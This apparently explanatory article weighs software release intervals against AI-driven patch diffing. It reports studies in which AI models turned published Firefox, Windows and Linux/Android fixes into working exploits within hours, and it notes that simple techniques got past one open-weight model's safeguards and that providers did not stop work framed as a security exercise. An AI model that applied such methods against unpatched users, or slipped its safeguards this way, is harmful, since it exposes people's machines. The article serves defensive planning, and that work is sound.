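# How often should software be released when attackers use AI to read every change?

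## What does a security fix reveal, and to whom?

A security fix is a change to a program that removes a vulnerability, or security flaw, which is a mistake that attackers could use to read private files or take over the machine, for example. Most software mistakes are only a nuisance, such as a window that freezes, but large programs still contain many vulnerabilities. Google (2026) counted 327 security fixes in a single release of its Chrome browser, version 152, in August 2026.

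Software makers send fixes to users in releases, which are new versions of the program, and most makers release on a schedule. The release interval is the time between planned releases, and a batch is everything that ships in one release. Security complicates the choice of interval because a fix protects only the computers that run it, while anyone who can read the fix can learn where the older version is weak. From the day outsiders can first read a fix until the day a particular computer runs it, the fix helps attackers target that computer without protecting it.

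### A missing length check

Suppose each photo file contains a caption and a number giving the caption's length. To show the caption, a photo viewer sets aside memory for 100 characters, reads the number, and copies that many characters without checking that they fit. People write short captions, so the mistake does no harm for years. But if a file gives the length as 5,000, the viewer writes far past that space and overwrites whatever else the program was keeping there. The fix is one new line of code that makes the viewer reject any caption longer than 100 characters.

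A programmer who sees that line added knows immediately that a photo with an overlong caption will make the older version misbehave. Such a line is called a bounds check. An earlier wording of Mozilla's *Security Bug Approval Process*, the rules for people who work on the Firefox browser, listed a bounds check first among its examples of an "obvious security fix".

Patch diffing means comparing the old and new versions of a program to find what a fix changed. In a real release, the line that reveals the flaw may sit among thousands that have nothing to do with security, so the attacker first has to notice it. A proof of concept is an input that triggers the flaw without giving the attacker control, such as a photo with a 5,000-character caption that crashes the viewer. An exploit is a photo that also lets the attacker read the victim's files or run programs on the victim's machine. Turning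 a proof of concept into an exploit can be hard, since browsers and operating systems have protections that often stop an attack at the crash. Even so, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, counts the proof of concept among the hardest steps, because it shows that the attacker has located the flaw, understands what sets it off and can trigger it on demand. The time to exploit is the time an attacker needs to get from a readable fix to a working exploit.

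The viewer's maker would normally also announce the flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Each flaw has one record, which according to the CVE Program's *About CVE* lets professionals be sure they are discussing the same issue. A record need not reveal much, and the fix itself is much more informative. Google's release note lists one critical flaw in Chrome 152 as CVE-2026-79282, with the words "Use after free in ANGLE". From this, a specialist learns the kind of mistake (the program keeps using memory it has already given up) and the component (part of Chrome's graphics code), but not the place in the code or the input that triggers it.

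If attackers had discovered the caption trick and used it before the maker had a fix, the flaw would have been a zero-day. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. Xiao and colleagues use the word more widely, for any flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about. Once a fix or a description is public, the flaw is an n-day on every machine still running the old version, where n is the number of days since publication. The flaw is then easier to exploit. Google's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* makes this point to administrators who are tempted to hurry only when attackers are already using a flaw. In *The Chromium Chronicle #32*, Ressler (2023) tells Chrome's developers not to keep a fix out of the version people already run just because the flaw is years old, since the public fix has made it easier to exploit.

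### From discovery to restart

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) divides the life of a flaw in Chrome into five steps: someone finds it, the team triages it (judges how serious it is and who should deal with it), a developer fixes it, Google releases an update, and the user restarts the browser. To see who can read the fix, it helps to separate writing the fix from adding it to the source code (the text programmers write), and releasing an update from installing it. Who can read the fix then depends mostly on whether the program is open-source, with its code in a public repository, or closed, with code only the maker can see.

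| Step | Who can read the fix: open-source program | Who can read the fix: closed program |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds the flaw | Nobody; no fix exists yet | Nobody; no fix exists yet |
| A developer writes the fix | The developers | The maker |
| The fix lands in the source code | Everybody | The maker |
| The maker releases an update | Everybody | Anybody able to compare the old and new program files |
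| A machine installs the update | Everybody | Anybody able to compare the files |
| The user restarts the program | Everybody | Anybody able to compare the files |

Software makers try to keep the early steps of a fix private. According to Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs*, outsiders can see only a security report's number in Firefox's bug tracker, and developers should test the fix on their own machines where possible, because anyone can view what runs on Mozilla's shared test servers. Organisations that have to prepare fixes together may agree on an embargo, a set time during which they all keep the flaw secret. Embargoes are getting harder to keep. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quoted a developer who found that AI agents could work out an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, well before the public patch.

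In an open-source project, any remaining secrecy ends when the fix lands. Its readers then include what Ressler calls "bad actors and exploit brokers", and Mozilla's *Security Bug Life Cycle* mentions both documented and suspected cases of outsiders watching Firefox changes for security patches. They may learn from more than the code, because developers normally explain each change in a message and comments, and add a test to check that the flaw is gone. For the photo viewer, that test would probably be a photo with an overlong caption, which is most of a proof of concept. Mozilla therefore tells its developers to keep any hint of security out of the messages and comments. It also used to hold back the tests until some weeks after the release, but now advises this only for flaws that are unusually hard to work out or trigger, because AI tools have often made the precaution "not worth the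 extra effort".

The written report of a flaw becomes public much later than the fix. Chromium, the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome, makes its reports public within about 14 weeks of adding the fix to its code, according to Google's *Chrome Security FAQ*. Mozilla usually waits six months.

Google writes that a fix in Chromium's main code typically takes weeks to reach the Stable channel, the version that the vast majority of people use. Until then, those people are still running the old version. Developers can shorten this delay for the more severe flaws by copying the fix straight into the current Stable version. A fix copied from the newest version of a program into an older one still in use is called a backport.

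Outsiders first see a fix to a closed-source program when the update ships. Microsoft releases most Windows fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, when, as Xiao and colleagues describe, it posts the changed files with a short advisory on each flaw. The files are binaries, which people can barely read. A decompiler can turn a binary back into something like source code, but without the variable names and structure that would help a reader understand the logic. Closed code therefore hides a fix until the update ships and slows down anyone who reads it afterward, but it doesn't protect against someone who finds the same flaw independently while the finished fix is waiting to be released.

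After the release, the update still has to reach users' machines. Many software makers use a staged rollout, sending the update to a small share of machines first and then to more if nothing breaks. Chrome has downloaded updates in the background since 2008, but an open browser keeps running the old code until the user restarts it. Google says that triage, fixing, testing and release take one to two days in total, presumably for fixes that go directly into Chrome's Stable channel, and that the wait for a restart can contribute significantly to the risk. Microsoft delivers some Windows fixes as hotpatches, which take effect without a restart.

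### The patch gap and its two parts

The full patch gap is the time from when outsiders can read a fix until a given machine runs it. It consists of the release wait, which lasts until an update is available, and the install lag, which lasts from then until the machine runs the update. Suppose the photo viewer is open-source and its fix becomes readable on 1 March. The maker releases the update on 15 March, and a user named Ana restarts her viewer on 25 March. Her release wait is 14 days and her install lag is 10, so her patch gap is 24 days. If the viewer were closed-source, outsiders could not read the fix before 15 March, and her patch gap would be only the 10-day install lag.

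Published figures for the patch gap are easy to misread because people use the term for different periods. Chrome's engineers mean the wait for a release. Ressler defines the patch gap as the time between landing a fix and shipping it in Stable, and Google's engineers measured the same period in the passage quoted in TechRadar's *Google will get faster at releasing Chrome security patches*, where the median falls from 33 days to 15. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a report on experiments at the research group Epoch AI, use the term for the whole period from publication of the fix to its reaching users. Xiao and colleagues use both meanings in one article. They introduce the patch gap as the period when some devices have not yet applied a patch, but the median gap of 19 days they give for Firefox covers only the time until release.

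Willis (2025), of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, reports that many people use "patch gap" to mean only the install lag. He adds an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap". For example, a chip maker may have a corrected driver ready before phone makers have built it into their updates. Phone owners cannot install the fix during that time, so if outsiders can already read it, the delay belongs to the release wait. Willis writes that, for the owner, the flaw is fixed only once the update is on the device.

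### Short intervals and long ones

Frequent releases get fixes to users sooner. A fix that lands just after a release waits a month for the next one if releases are monthly and a week if they are weekly, unless the maker ships it separately. Each release also contains fewer changes, so engineers have less to search through when users report that an update broke something. Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Fresher features, faster fixes*, gave both reasons for Chrome's move from a four-week to a two-week interval in September 2026. They also argued that short cycles make it easier to manage the growing number of fixes that AI tools and outside reports bring in.

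Long intervals suit administrators who look after other people's computers. An update can break software that a company depends on, so careful administrators test it first, and they can plan the testing and restarts better if updates are few and come on known dates. In its update FAQ, Google advises letting Chrome update itself, arguing that manual updates create most of the work. But Google also keeps a slower channel for companies, Extended Stable, on an eight-week cycle according to SC Media's *Google Chrome accelerates release cycle to bi-weekly updates*. The other argument for long intervals is that a large batch may hide a fix among other changes, especially a silent fix, which the maker publishes without saying that it concerns security. Ressler told Chrome's developers not to bother disguising fixes, because attackers would work around it. Mozilla long thought otherwise, and changed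 its mind only when AI tools could analyse most fixes unaided, according to its current *Security Bug Approval Process*.

### The cost of reading every change

Anyone could always read open-source fixes, and specialists could always compare binaries. Users were protected because few people had the necessary skill and the work took them a long time. Attackers also had many changes to search. An older version of *Security bugs*, part of the documentation for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, refers to "thousands of changes and fixes" every month, with security fixes handled like the rest. Even after picking out the right change, an attacker needed an expert to turn it into an exploit. WannaCry, malicious software that spread across the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft had published the fix. Xiao and colleagues cite it as an example of how much time defenders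 used to have when this work was slow and specialised.

AI models have made it cheap to turn a security fix into a working exploit. Ament and colleagues used an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, to build working exploits for Firefox from published fixes for about $1,000 of computing per version, though similar attempts on Chrome failed. Xiao and colleagues produced exploits from Windows binaries without any source code. Attackers have also taken an interest. In November 2026, Google found a framework that automates this work (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). An attacker still has to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but writing the exploit was the step for which experts were hardest to find.

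AI also gives attackers more fixes to read. Google's developers now use AI to find and repair flaws, and Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 flaws, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Each fix appears in the public Chromium code before most users receive it.

The 24-day patch gap in Ana's photo viewer does her no harm if attackers need a month to turn the new line of code into an exploit. If they need two days, she is exposed for 22 days.

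## Why do engineers prefer small, frequent releases?

Gene Kim, who worked on early surveys of software teams, writes in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that releasing a new version could once take hundreds of risky manual steps and cause so much disruption that companies did it only once a year. By 2013, the surveys suggested that reliable teams released smaller batches far more often. Engineers prefer small, frequent releases mostly because of what happens when a release goes wrong.

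### Finding the bad change

Suppose the new version of the photo viewer crashes when people print, and the old version didn't. One of the changes in the batch caused the crash. Engineers can find it by bisection, testing a version that contains only the first half of the changes. If that version crashes, the bad change is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. They then split that half in two and test again. Each test halves the list, so a batch of 1,000 changes takes about 10 tests and a batch of 30 takes about 5.

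The saving is modest because the smaller batch has 3% of the changes but still needs half the tests. If each test takes half an hour, engineers save two and a half hours, and a computer can run the tests overnight. The saving is larger when the test is unreliable, because one wrong result sends the rest of the search into the wrong half of the changes. With a test that is right 90% of the time, a 10-step search finds the faulty change about 35% of the time, and a 5-step search about 59% of the time. Engineers can repeat each test to be sure, but that adds more time to the longer search.

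Large batches also tend to contain several faults. If one change in a hundred is bad, a batch of 1,000 has about ten faults, while a batch of 30 almost always has one or none. Finding ten faults one after another takes about 100 tests in the large batch and about 50 if they are spread over small ones, so the number of tests again falls only by half. The bigger problem is that the ten faults interfere with one another. For example, engineers can't test printing in a viewer that crashes on opening. A half-batch may also fail because of a different fault from the one they are looking for, and the search then ends at the wrong change.

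Other faults appear only when changes are combined. One change might make the viewer load the next photo in advance, and another might clear the viewer's memory whenever the user zooms in. Each works alone, but together they crash the program. A batch of 1,000 changes contains 499,500 possible pairs, and a batch of 30 contains 435. This comparison overstates the advantage of small batches, because a new change can also clash with code that shipped years ago. But when a small release fails in this way, one of the two changes has usually already been running on users' machines without trouble, so the team can remove the new one. In a large batch both are new, and other new code may already depend on them.

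When releases are frequent, programmers also still remember the changes they wrote. The average change is about two weeks old when it ships in a monthly batch, and three or four days old in a weekly one. A programmer with the change fresh in mind can often guess the cause from the first complaint, without any bisection. This benefit is less clear when AI wrote the change. DORA put the probability that AI use leaves developers' sense of owning their code intact at 78%, but 61% of its respondents had never used AI agents that make changes without close supervision. Agents write much more code now, and there may be nobody who remembers writing it.

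### Taking a release back

If a release breaks something important, its maker may prefer to get users working again before looking for the cause. A rollback does this quickly by returning users to the previous version, but it withdraws every change in the release. If 5% of the changes are security fixes, rolling back a release of 1,000 changes because of one printing fault removes about 50 fixes, while rolling back a release of 30 removes one or two.

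If the maker of a closed-source program rolls back a release that contains security fixes, users are worse off than if the fixes had never shipped, because attackers can study the fixes while users are back on the vulnerable version. The maker can avoid this by leaving the release in place and quickly shipping another without the change that caused the fault, but it has to find that change first, while users put up with the fault.

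AI makes small, frequent releases more important, because a company that writes more changes and keeps the same release interval ends up with larger batches. At Spotify, the number of changes merged each month more than doubled with AI, and the company revised its testing and its capacity for rollbacks, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The journalist Jennifer Riggins, interviewed in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026), quotes Anthropic's figures of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. If all of those changes went into one program, a monthly release at the September rate would contain more than 900,000. Bisection could find a faulty change among them in about 20 tests, but withdrawing the release would probably do a good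 deal of damage.

### What surveys of software teams can show

The best-known evidence for frequent releases comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group that became part of Google Cloud in 2018. Its latest annual survey collected answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals between 13 June and 21 July 2025. There will be no 2026 edition (Circei, 2026, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*).

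DORA measures throughput and instability. Throughput combines how often a team releases, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. Instability combines the share of releases that need immediate repair with the share that are themselves unplanned repairs. In 2025, about 16% of respondents released several times a day and 45% at least once a week, while 24% released less than once a month. 38% said that more than 16% of their releases needed repair.

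DORA sorted the teams into seven profiles. Two of them, with about 40% of respondents, combine high throughput with low instability, and DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is "a myth". These teams show that it is possible to be fast and stable, but not that releasing often made them stable. Excellent automated tests, for example, may be what allows a team to release every day and rarely break anything. A further 15% of respondents were in teams that DORA calls "stable and methodical". Their lower throughput doesn't seem to have hurt them, since they have good products and little burnout.

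The profiles seem somewhat rough. DORA describes one, which covers 7% of respondents, as having low throughput and high instability, yet also uses it as an example of speed without stability. RedMonk (2025), an industry analyst firm, points out that the profiles change from year to year, which makes trends hard to follow.

DORA says in a footnote that it is comparing people and can't be sure of the underlying causes. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, says in KubeFM's *Why Better Metrics Do Not Guarantee Better Delivery* (2026) that teams get better by improving the skills and conditions behind the numbers, not by chasing the numbers. If he is right, a manager who orders weekly releases and changes nothing else shouldn't expect the same results as teams that worked their way to weekly releases.

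The findings on AI are less favorable to advocates of speed. In the 2024 survey, more AI use was associated with slightly lower throughput and higher instability. In 2025 it was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability. Harvey told TechTarget that throughput should be expected to improve before stability, because the pressure is always to move faster. DORA suspects the instability is partly due to AI producing larger batches of code, which are harder to review.

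DORA found no sign that instability did less harm in teams that used more AI. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. Some people argue that mistakes matter less if a team can correct them quickly, and DORA was testing a version of that argument.

DORA also studied teams that work in small batches, meaning that their developers change few lines of code at a time, put few changes into each release and have tasks they can finish quickly. In these teams, AI use was more strongly associated with good products than in other teams. It was also associated with less friction at work, a benefit other teams didn't see. The gain in how effective individual developers felt was slightly smaller, but DORA considers the trade-off worthwhile overall. It lists no effect of small batches on the instability that comes with AI, even though the engineering argument suggests there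 should be one.

All of these answers are self-reported, and developers can misjudge their own speed. DORA itself cites an experiment by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, in which developers who were 19% slower with AI believed it had made them 20% more efficient. A single survey also measures each team at only one point in time. A team that has just adopted AI may be in the one-to-three-month dip in productivity that DORA described in May 2026, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026).

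An experiment that randomly assigned teams to long or short release intervals would give stronger evidence, but it would be hard to run. Many developers declined to take part in METR's second experiment on developer productivity because they didn't want to work without AI. For that reason, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calls the results an unreliable signal. Teams used to releasing every day would probably be just as reluctant to go back to releasing twice a year.

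Many respondents to the DORA survey presumably run web services, where a release goes onto the company's own servers and users don't have to install anything. Browser and operating system updates take time to be installed on users' devices, so the survey's results may not apply to them. DORA's measure of instability also counts unplanned releases that repair faults users notice, so a team that rushes out an emergency security fix could look less stable than a team that leaves the flaw open until the next planned release.

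### Firefox before and after 2011

In 2011 Mozilla went from releasing a major version of Firefox roughly once a year to releasing one every six weeks. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared versions from before and after the switch, using Mozilla's crash reports and bug tracker. With the shorter interval, users did not encounter significantly more bugs after release, and developers fixed bugs faster. But developers fixed a smaller share of reported bugs, and when the browser crashed, it did so sooner after starting.

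So the short interval did no obvious harm, but it didn't clearly improve the browser either. Developers who fix bugs faster and leave more of them unfixed may be choosing the easy ones, and a deadline every six weeks could encourage that.

In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues (2015) analysed 312,502 runs of Firefox tests from 2006 to 2012, most of them manual, to see how testing changed. With a short interval between releases, testers covered a narrower range but tested the riskiest features more thoroughly. The work was spread more evenly, with a smaller rush before each release. But Mozilla found it harder to keep a large community of volunteer testers, the tests became less varied, and deadlines had more influence on the work.

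Frequent releases don't guarantee that a finished change is released quickly, because the wait also depends on how many stages the change has to pass through. In *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle on the Integration Delay of Addressed Issues*, da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) studied 72,114 Firefox issue reports. After Firefox switched to rapid releases, a finished change took a median of 50 days longer to reach a release. A likely reason is that old Firefox versions received small updates between the major ones, and a fix could go straight into the next small update. Under the new system, an ordinary change first spent about six weeks in each of two test versions.

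All three studies compare Firefox with its own past, but Mozilla introduced new test versions at the same time as it changed the release interval, and websites, computers and rival browsers were changing too. The studies also count bugs of every kind. Security fixes are a small part of the total, and Mozilla can treat them differently.

### Good reasons to batch

Every release takes some work that doesn't depend on its size, such as the final round of testing, the release notes and the extra support calls. If that work takes two days, monthly releases take 24 days a year and weekly releases take 104. Automation can reduce this work a lot, which is largely why teams with good automated tests can release often. A team that tests by hand, or that makes software for hospital equipment and has to document every version, may be right to wait longer between releases. Waiting also gives slow faults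 time to appear, such as a memory leak that crashes the program only after a week of use.

Frequent releases also leave a maker with more old versions to support. If it promises six months of support for each version, it has about 6 versions to maintain with monthly releases and about 26 with weekly ones, and it may have to backport each security fix to all of them. Browser makers mostly avoid this by moving everyone to the newest version. Companies that sell software to factories or banks often can't, because the customer decides when to update. Shorter intervals between releases leave less time to catch a bad change in testing before it reaches the public, and some faulty updates have reached everyone at once.

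### Releasing fixes faster than features

Many of these objections concern features, and security fixes don't have to wait for features. A maker can keep a copy of the current version, add only backported fixes to it, and release that copy every week. New features go into the newest code and come out monthly or quarterly. Administrators then get a small weekly update that is unlikely to change how anything works, and they can plan careful testing around the feature releases.

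This arrangement also makes rollback safer. If the 50 security fixes among the month's 1,000 changes go out in four weekly releases of 12 or 13, the other 950 changes can follow in a feature release at the end of the month. If that release breaks printing, the maker can return users to the last weekly release, which already contains the fixes.

Releasing security fixes separately from features means developers have to add each fix twice, once to the newest code and once to the version in use. The longer the interval between feature releases, the more the two versions differ and the more often a fix written for one won't work in the other. Some flaws need a redesign too large to backport. A security-only release also makes the fixes easier for attackers to find, because they aren't mixed in with many other changes.

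## How fast can AI turn a published fix into an attack?

Researchers could turn some security fixes into attacks automatically long before language models could write code. In 2008, *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, by Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, described a tool that took a flawed program and Microsoft's fixed version and produced an input that attacked the flawed one. The tool succeeded on all five flaws tested in Windows software, taking from 28 seconds to a little over six minutes.

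### Five Windows fixes in 2008

Programmers often fix a flaw by adding a check, and the tool made use of this. For example, a photo that fails the photo viewer's new length check will probably crash the old version. An ordinary comparison program first listed the checks that Microsoft had added. The tool then worked out the conditions an input must meet to reach a new check and fail it, and a solver (a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions) found such an input. Finally, the researchers ran the input on the old version to confirm that it did harm. The comparison took up to six minutes, and the remaining steps took between 6 and 104 seconds.

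The tool handled only flaws that Microsoft had fixed by adding a check. If the photo viewer's maker had instead set aside more memory for captions, the tool would have had no new check to use. It also had few changes to search. In the case with the most changes, the comparison listed 26 changed or new functions (named sections of a program), and the right check would have been the third one tried, while in the other four cases it would have been the first.

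Brumley and colleagues used "exploit" for any input that makes a program do something unsafe, including crash. One of their inputs read files that a web server was supposed to protect, and one froze the whole machine. The other three at first only crashed a program, and the researchers had to launch them repeatedly to gain control of it. In an April 2008 blog post, *Automatic patch-based exploit generation*, the security firm Errata Security called the paper overstated, because a working attack takes many steps and the tool automated one of them, in certain cases. That seems mostly fair, since the tool reliably produced only a proof of concept.

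The researchers worried most about the way Microsoft sent out updates. It took about 24 hours for 80% of machines to contact Windows Update, so the first people to receive a fix could attack the others before they downloaded it. One remedy the researchers proposed was to send everyone the update in encrypted form and publish the short key later, so that all machines could install it at once. But machines that were switched off when the key was published would still install the fix late, and users would have to wait for a fix that was already on their disks. Encryption would also not help an open-source program, where anyone can read the fix before there is an update to encrypt.

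For most flaws, people still wrote exploits by hand, which usually took weeks. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in equipment that companies use for remote access, took about two weeks.

### From a crash to control

Brumley later helped build ExploitBench, which tests the steps his tool had left out. It covers 41 fixed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the AI model being tested receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix. An automatic grader then checks for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses.

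*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May every Anthropic model tested could trigger the flaws, but almost none could get much further. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and made available only to selected organisations, gained full control of V8 with 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model on the scoreboard gained full control, and it did so twice, with specially built software around it.

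Some of these flaws had public exploits that may have been in the models' training data, but memorization doesn't seem to explain everything. For one flaw from 2023, Mythos Preview wrote a more reliable exploit than the published ones. Seunghyun Lee, who built ExploitBench with Brumley, had once discussed the same plan with the person who wrote a public exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

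A second benchmark, ExploitGym, gives the model a proof of concept, so it measures only whether the model can turn a crash into control of the target. With a two-hour limit and some of the usual protections switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks and the older Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. On another 69 tasks, Mythos Preview exploited a different flaw from the one it was given.

### Eighteen fixes for Firefox

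The benchmarks measured what the models could do, but software makers also need to know how long they take. In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues timed them on 18 fixes that Mozilla had shipped in February and March for SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each fix, the model received the changed code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix, built to report memory errors. It could run commands and edit text, but it had no internet access and did not see Mozilla's advisory or the original report of the flaw.

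The researchers also removed the test that Mozilla's developers had written for each fix. This made the task harder than it would often be now, because Mozilla no longer advises its developers to hold back most tests.

The first task was to write a proof of concept, which counted only if it crashed the old engine and left the new one running. With three attempts per fix, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 2 of the 18 fixes, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14. Mythos Preview produced its first proof of concept in about 12 minutes and had 13 within 40 minutes. The last took roughly three hours.

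Xiao and colleagues then gave the best three models 50 attempts at each fix. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on 7 of the 18 fixes, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one. Consistency matters to an attacker on a small budget, who would have to rerun a less consistent model many times.

The second task was to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a secret file that JavaScript is not allowed to open. Mythos Preview did this for 8 of the 18 fixes, Opus 4.8 for two, Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 for one each, and the other two models for none. Mythos Preview's first exploit took just under an hour. Mozilla had published that fix 18 days before it released Firefox 148, so an attacker with the same model could have had a working exploit for the engine for nearly all of those 18 days.

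The researchers used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days, and worked out afterward what an attacker could have done. Nobody attacked Firefox in those 18 days. The times also favor the attacker, because for each fix Xiao and colleagues added the time of the fastest successful attempt at the proof of concept to that of the fastest successful attempt at the exploit. The eight exploits took "roughly 12 hours", which appears to be the time for the slowest of them if all the attempts run side by side. An attacker can do that by paying for more computing, but would need longer to work through the fixes one at a time.

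An attacker may need only one exploit. If 8 in 18 is a typical success rate and each fix is an independent chance, a batch with five such fixes would yield at least one exploit about 95% of the time.

### Windows without the source code

The Windows test used 21 kernel fixes that Microsoft published in January and February 2026, after the training data of all the models ended, so they couldn't have remembered these flaws. The model received the old and new binaries instead of source code, along with a decompiler's reconstruction of the old one, a list of the functions that differed, and Microsoft's short advisory. The researchers prepared the reconstructions and comparisons beforehand, which took about two hours of computing for all the files and isn't included in the times. The model worked on a live copy of Windows that crashed as soon as a memory error occurred.

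Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each used 13 of the 21 flaws to crash Windows, Opus 4.8 used 15, and Mythos Preview used 18. Mythos Preview needed 31 minutes for its first crash and less than six hours for all 18, at a total cost of about $2,200, or $120 each. Closed code therefore delayed the strongest model very little. Its first proof of concept took less than 20 minutes longer than for Firefox, although the two sets of flaws are too different for an exact comparison.

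For 8 of the 21 flaws, Mythos Preview went beyond a crash and wrote an exploit that took an ordinary user's account to full control. No other model did this, although Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts. The eight exploits cost about $15,700 in total, or roughly $2,000 each, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. Axios reported both counts correctly, but it described the first crash as a "proof-of-concept exploit", which could easily make readers think Mythos Preview had written 18 exploits.

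Microsoft publishes an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and it had rated 14 of the 21 "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 13 of these and wrote a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues think Microsoft calibrated the ratings to the abilities of human researchers. If they are right, administrators who install the "likely" fixes first and delay the others are counting on attackers to lack skills that AI can increasingly supply.

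### What the June study left out

The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine running alone. In the browser, that engine runs inside a sandbox, which keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker who controls the engine usually needs another flaw to escape the sandbox, so the eight exploits were only part of an attack on a Firefox user.

The Windows flaws have the opposite limitation, because they are useful only to someone who can already run a program on the machine. Attackers often get that far through a browser flaw or an email attachment, and a kernel exploit then gives them control of the whole machine.

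In June, ordinary attackers also couldn't use the models as Xiao and colleagues did, because Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations and the researchers had turned off the public models' safeguards. The researchers were testing their own company's models, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models are powerful. Automatic graders reran every submission, which makes the counts hard to inflate, but an independent test was still desirable.

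For choosing release intervals, the June study's most important omission is the search for security fixes. Somebody had already picked them out, so the model always started from a change known to repair a flaw. Real attackers would first have to find that change among everything else in the repository or the update. The study therefore measures the time to exploit a fix once the attacker has found it, and can't show whether a large batch would have hidden it.

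### Attacking the whole browser

In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of Mythos Preview's ability to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Three months later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits by itself. They also found that simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Anthropic's models when their safeguards were on.

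Other researchers have found that open-weight models are somewhat further behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the delay at 4 to 7 months for two models that came before GLM-5.3, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar estimate for GLM-5.3. These delays are all shorter than a year, so a software maker that changes its release process once a year should plan for attackers who can download models as capable as those only a few laboratories have today.

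In October experiments at Epoch AI, Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to attack the complete Firefox browser. Opening a web page had to be enough for the attack to read a file on the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The model had 48 hours for each attempt, and its fastest success took 12. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 per version, using only what was public on the day each version came out.

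The model also had to find the fixes itself, a step that Xiao and colleagues had done for their models. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model was first told to look for fixes that weren't yet in the released version. It then identified which changes concerned security and chose which flaws to use without further help.

These attacks would have worked even on people who installed every update immediately, because they exploited flaws whose fixes Mozilla had published in its code but not yet released. Firefox 159, which closed one of these flaws, came out on 27 October, so the six earlier versions were each the newest for just under a week on average. An attacker who started on release day and took two days would have had more than four days left before the next update.

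The result is less alarming because published fixes alone would not have been enough to reach the user's files in the most recent versions. A flaw from those fixes gave the model only limited control of the browser, and Firefox's protections still kept it away from the files. It got past them with a second, unpublished flaw, which KIberblick reports that it rediscovered in every attempt. Ament and colleagues told Mozilla about this flaw, and they expect the repair in Firefox 159 to make similar attacks harder. If Mozilla had already fixed it, the model might have failed.

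But a model that can find one such flaw can probably find another. For the same reason, Ament and colleagues advise software makers not to publish several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. That advice is an argument against large batches, at least for open-source programs.

The low cost per attack excludes a lot of preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic offline copy of the environment. They spent about as much on Chrome without compromising it, but they don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

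None of the companies offering GLM-5.3 refused or interrupted the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but they write that a real attacker would have done everything else they did.

### Linux fixes and Android phones

Android uses the Linux kernel, so a public Linux fix can expose a flaw in phones that don't have it yet. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) tested how many of these fixes AI could turn into attacks on Android. The study used publicly available models and started with 33 months of Linux flaws from the CVE catalogue. Automatic filters removed flaws that an ordinary phone app couldn't reach or that did only minor harm, which left 152.

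An AI agent first had to trigger each flaw from an ordinary app on a simulated phone, starting from the published fix and without a ready-made proof of concept. It succeeded with 38 flaws. The researchers then told the agent to turn the flaw into full control of the phone, without advising it how. It produced 17 exploits that passed an independent check with the phone's normal protections on. The median successful case took the agent 14.3 hours and cost $321.

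Shehada and Qian also tested whether the exploits would work more than once, which matters because a failed attack may alert the victim. In 170 fresh trials, the median exploit worked 90% of the time. On real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, 12 of 14 trials succeeded. The victim would still have to install the attacker's app first.

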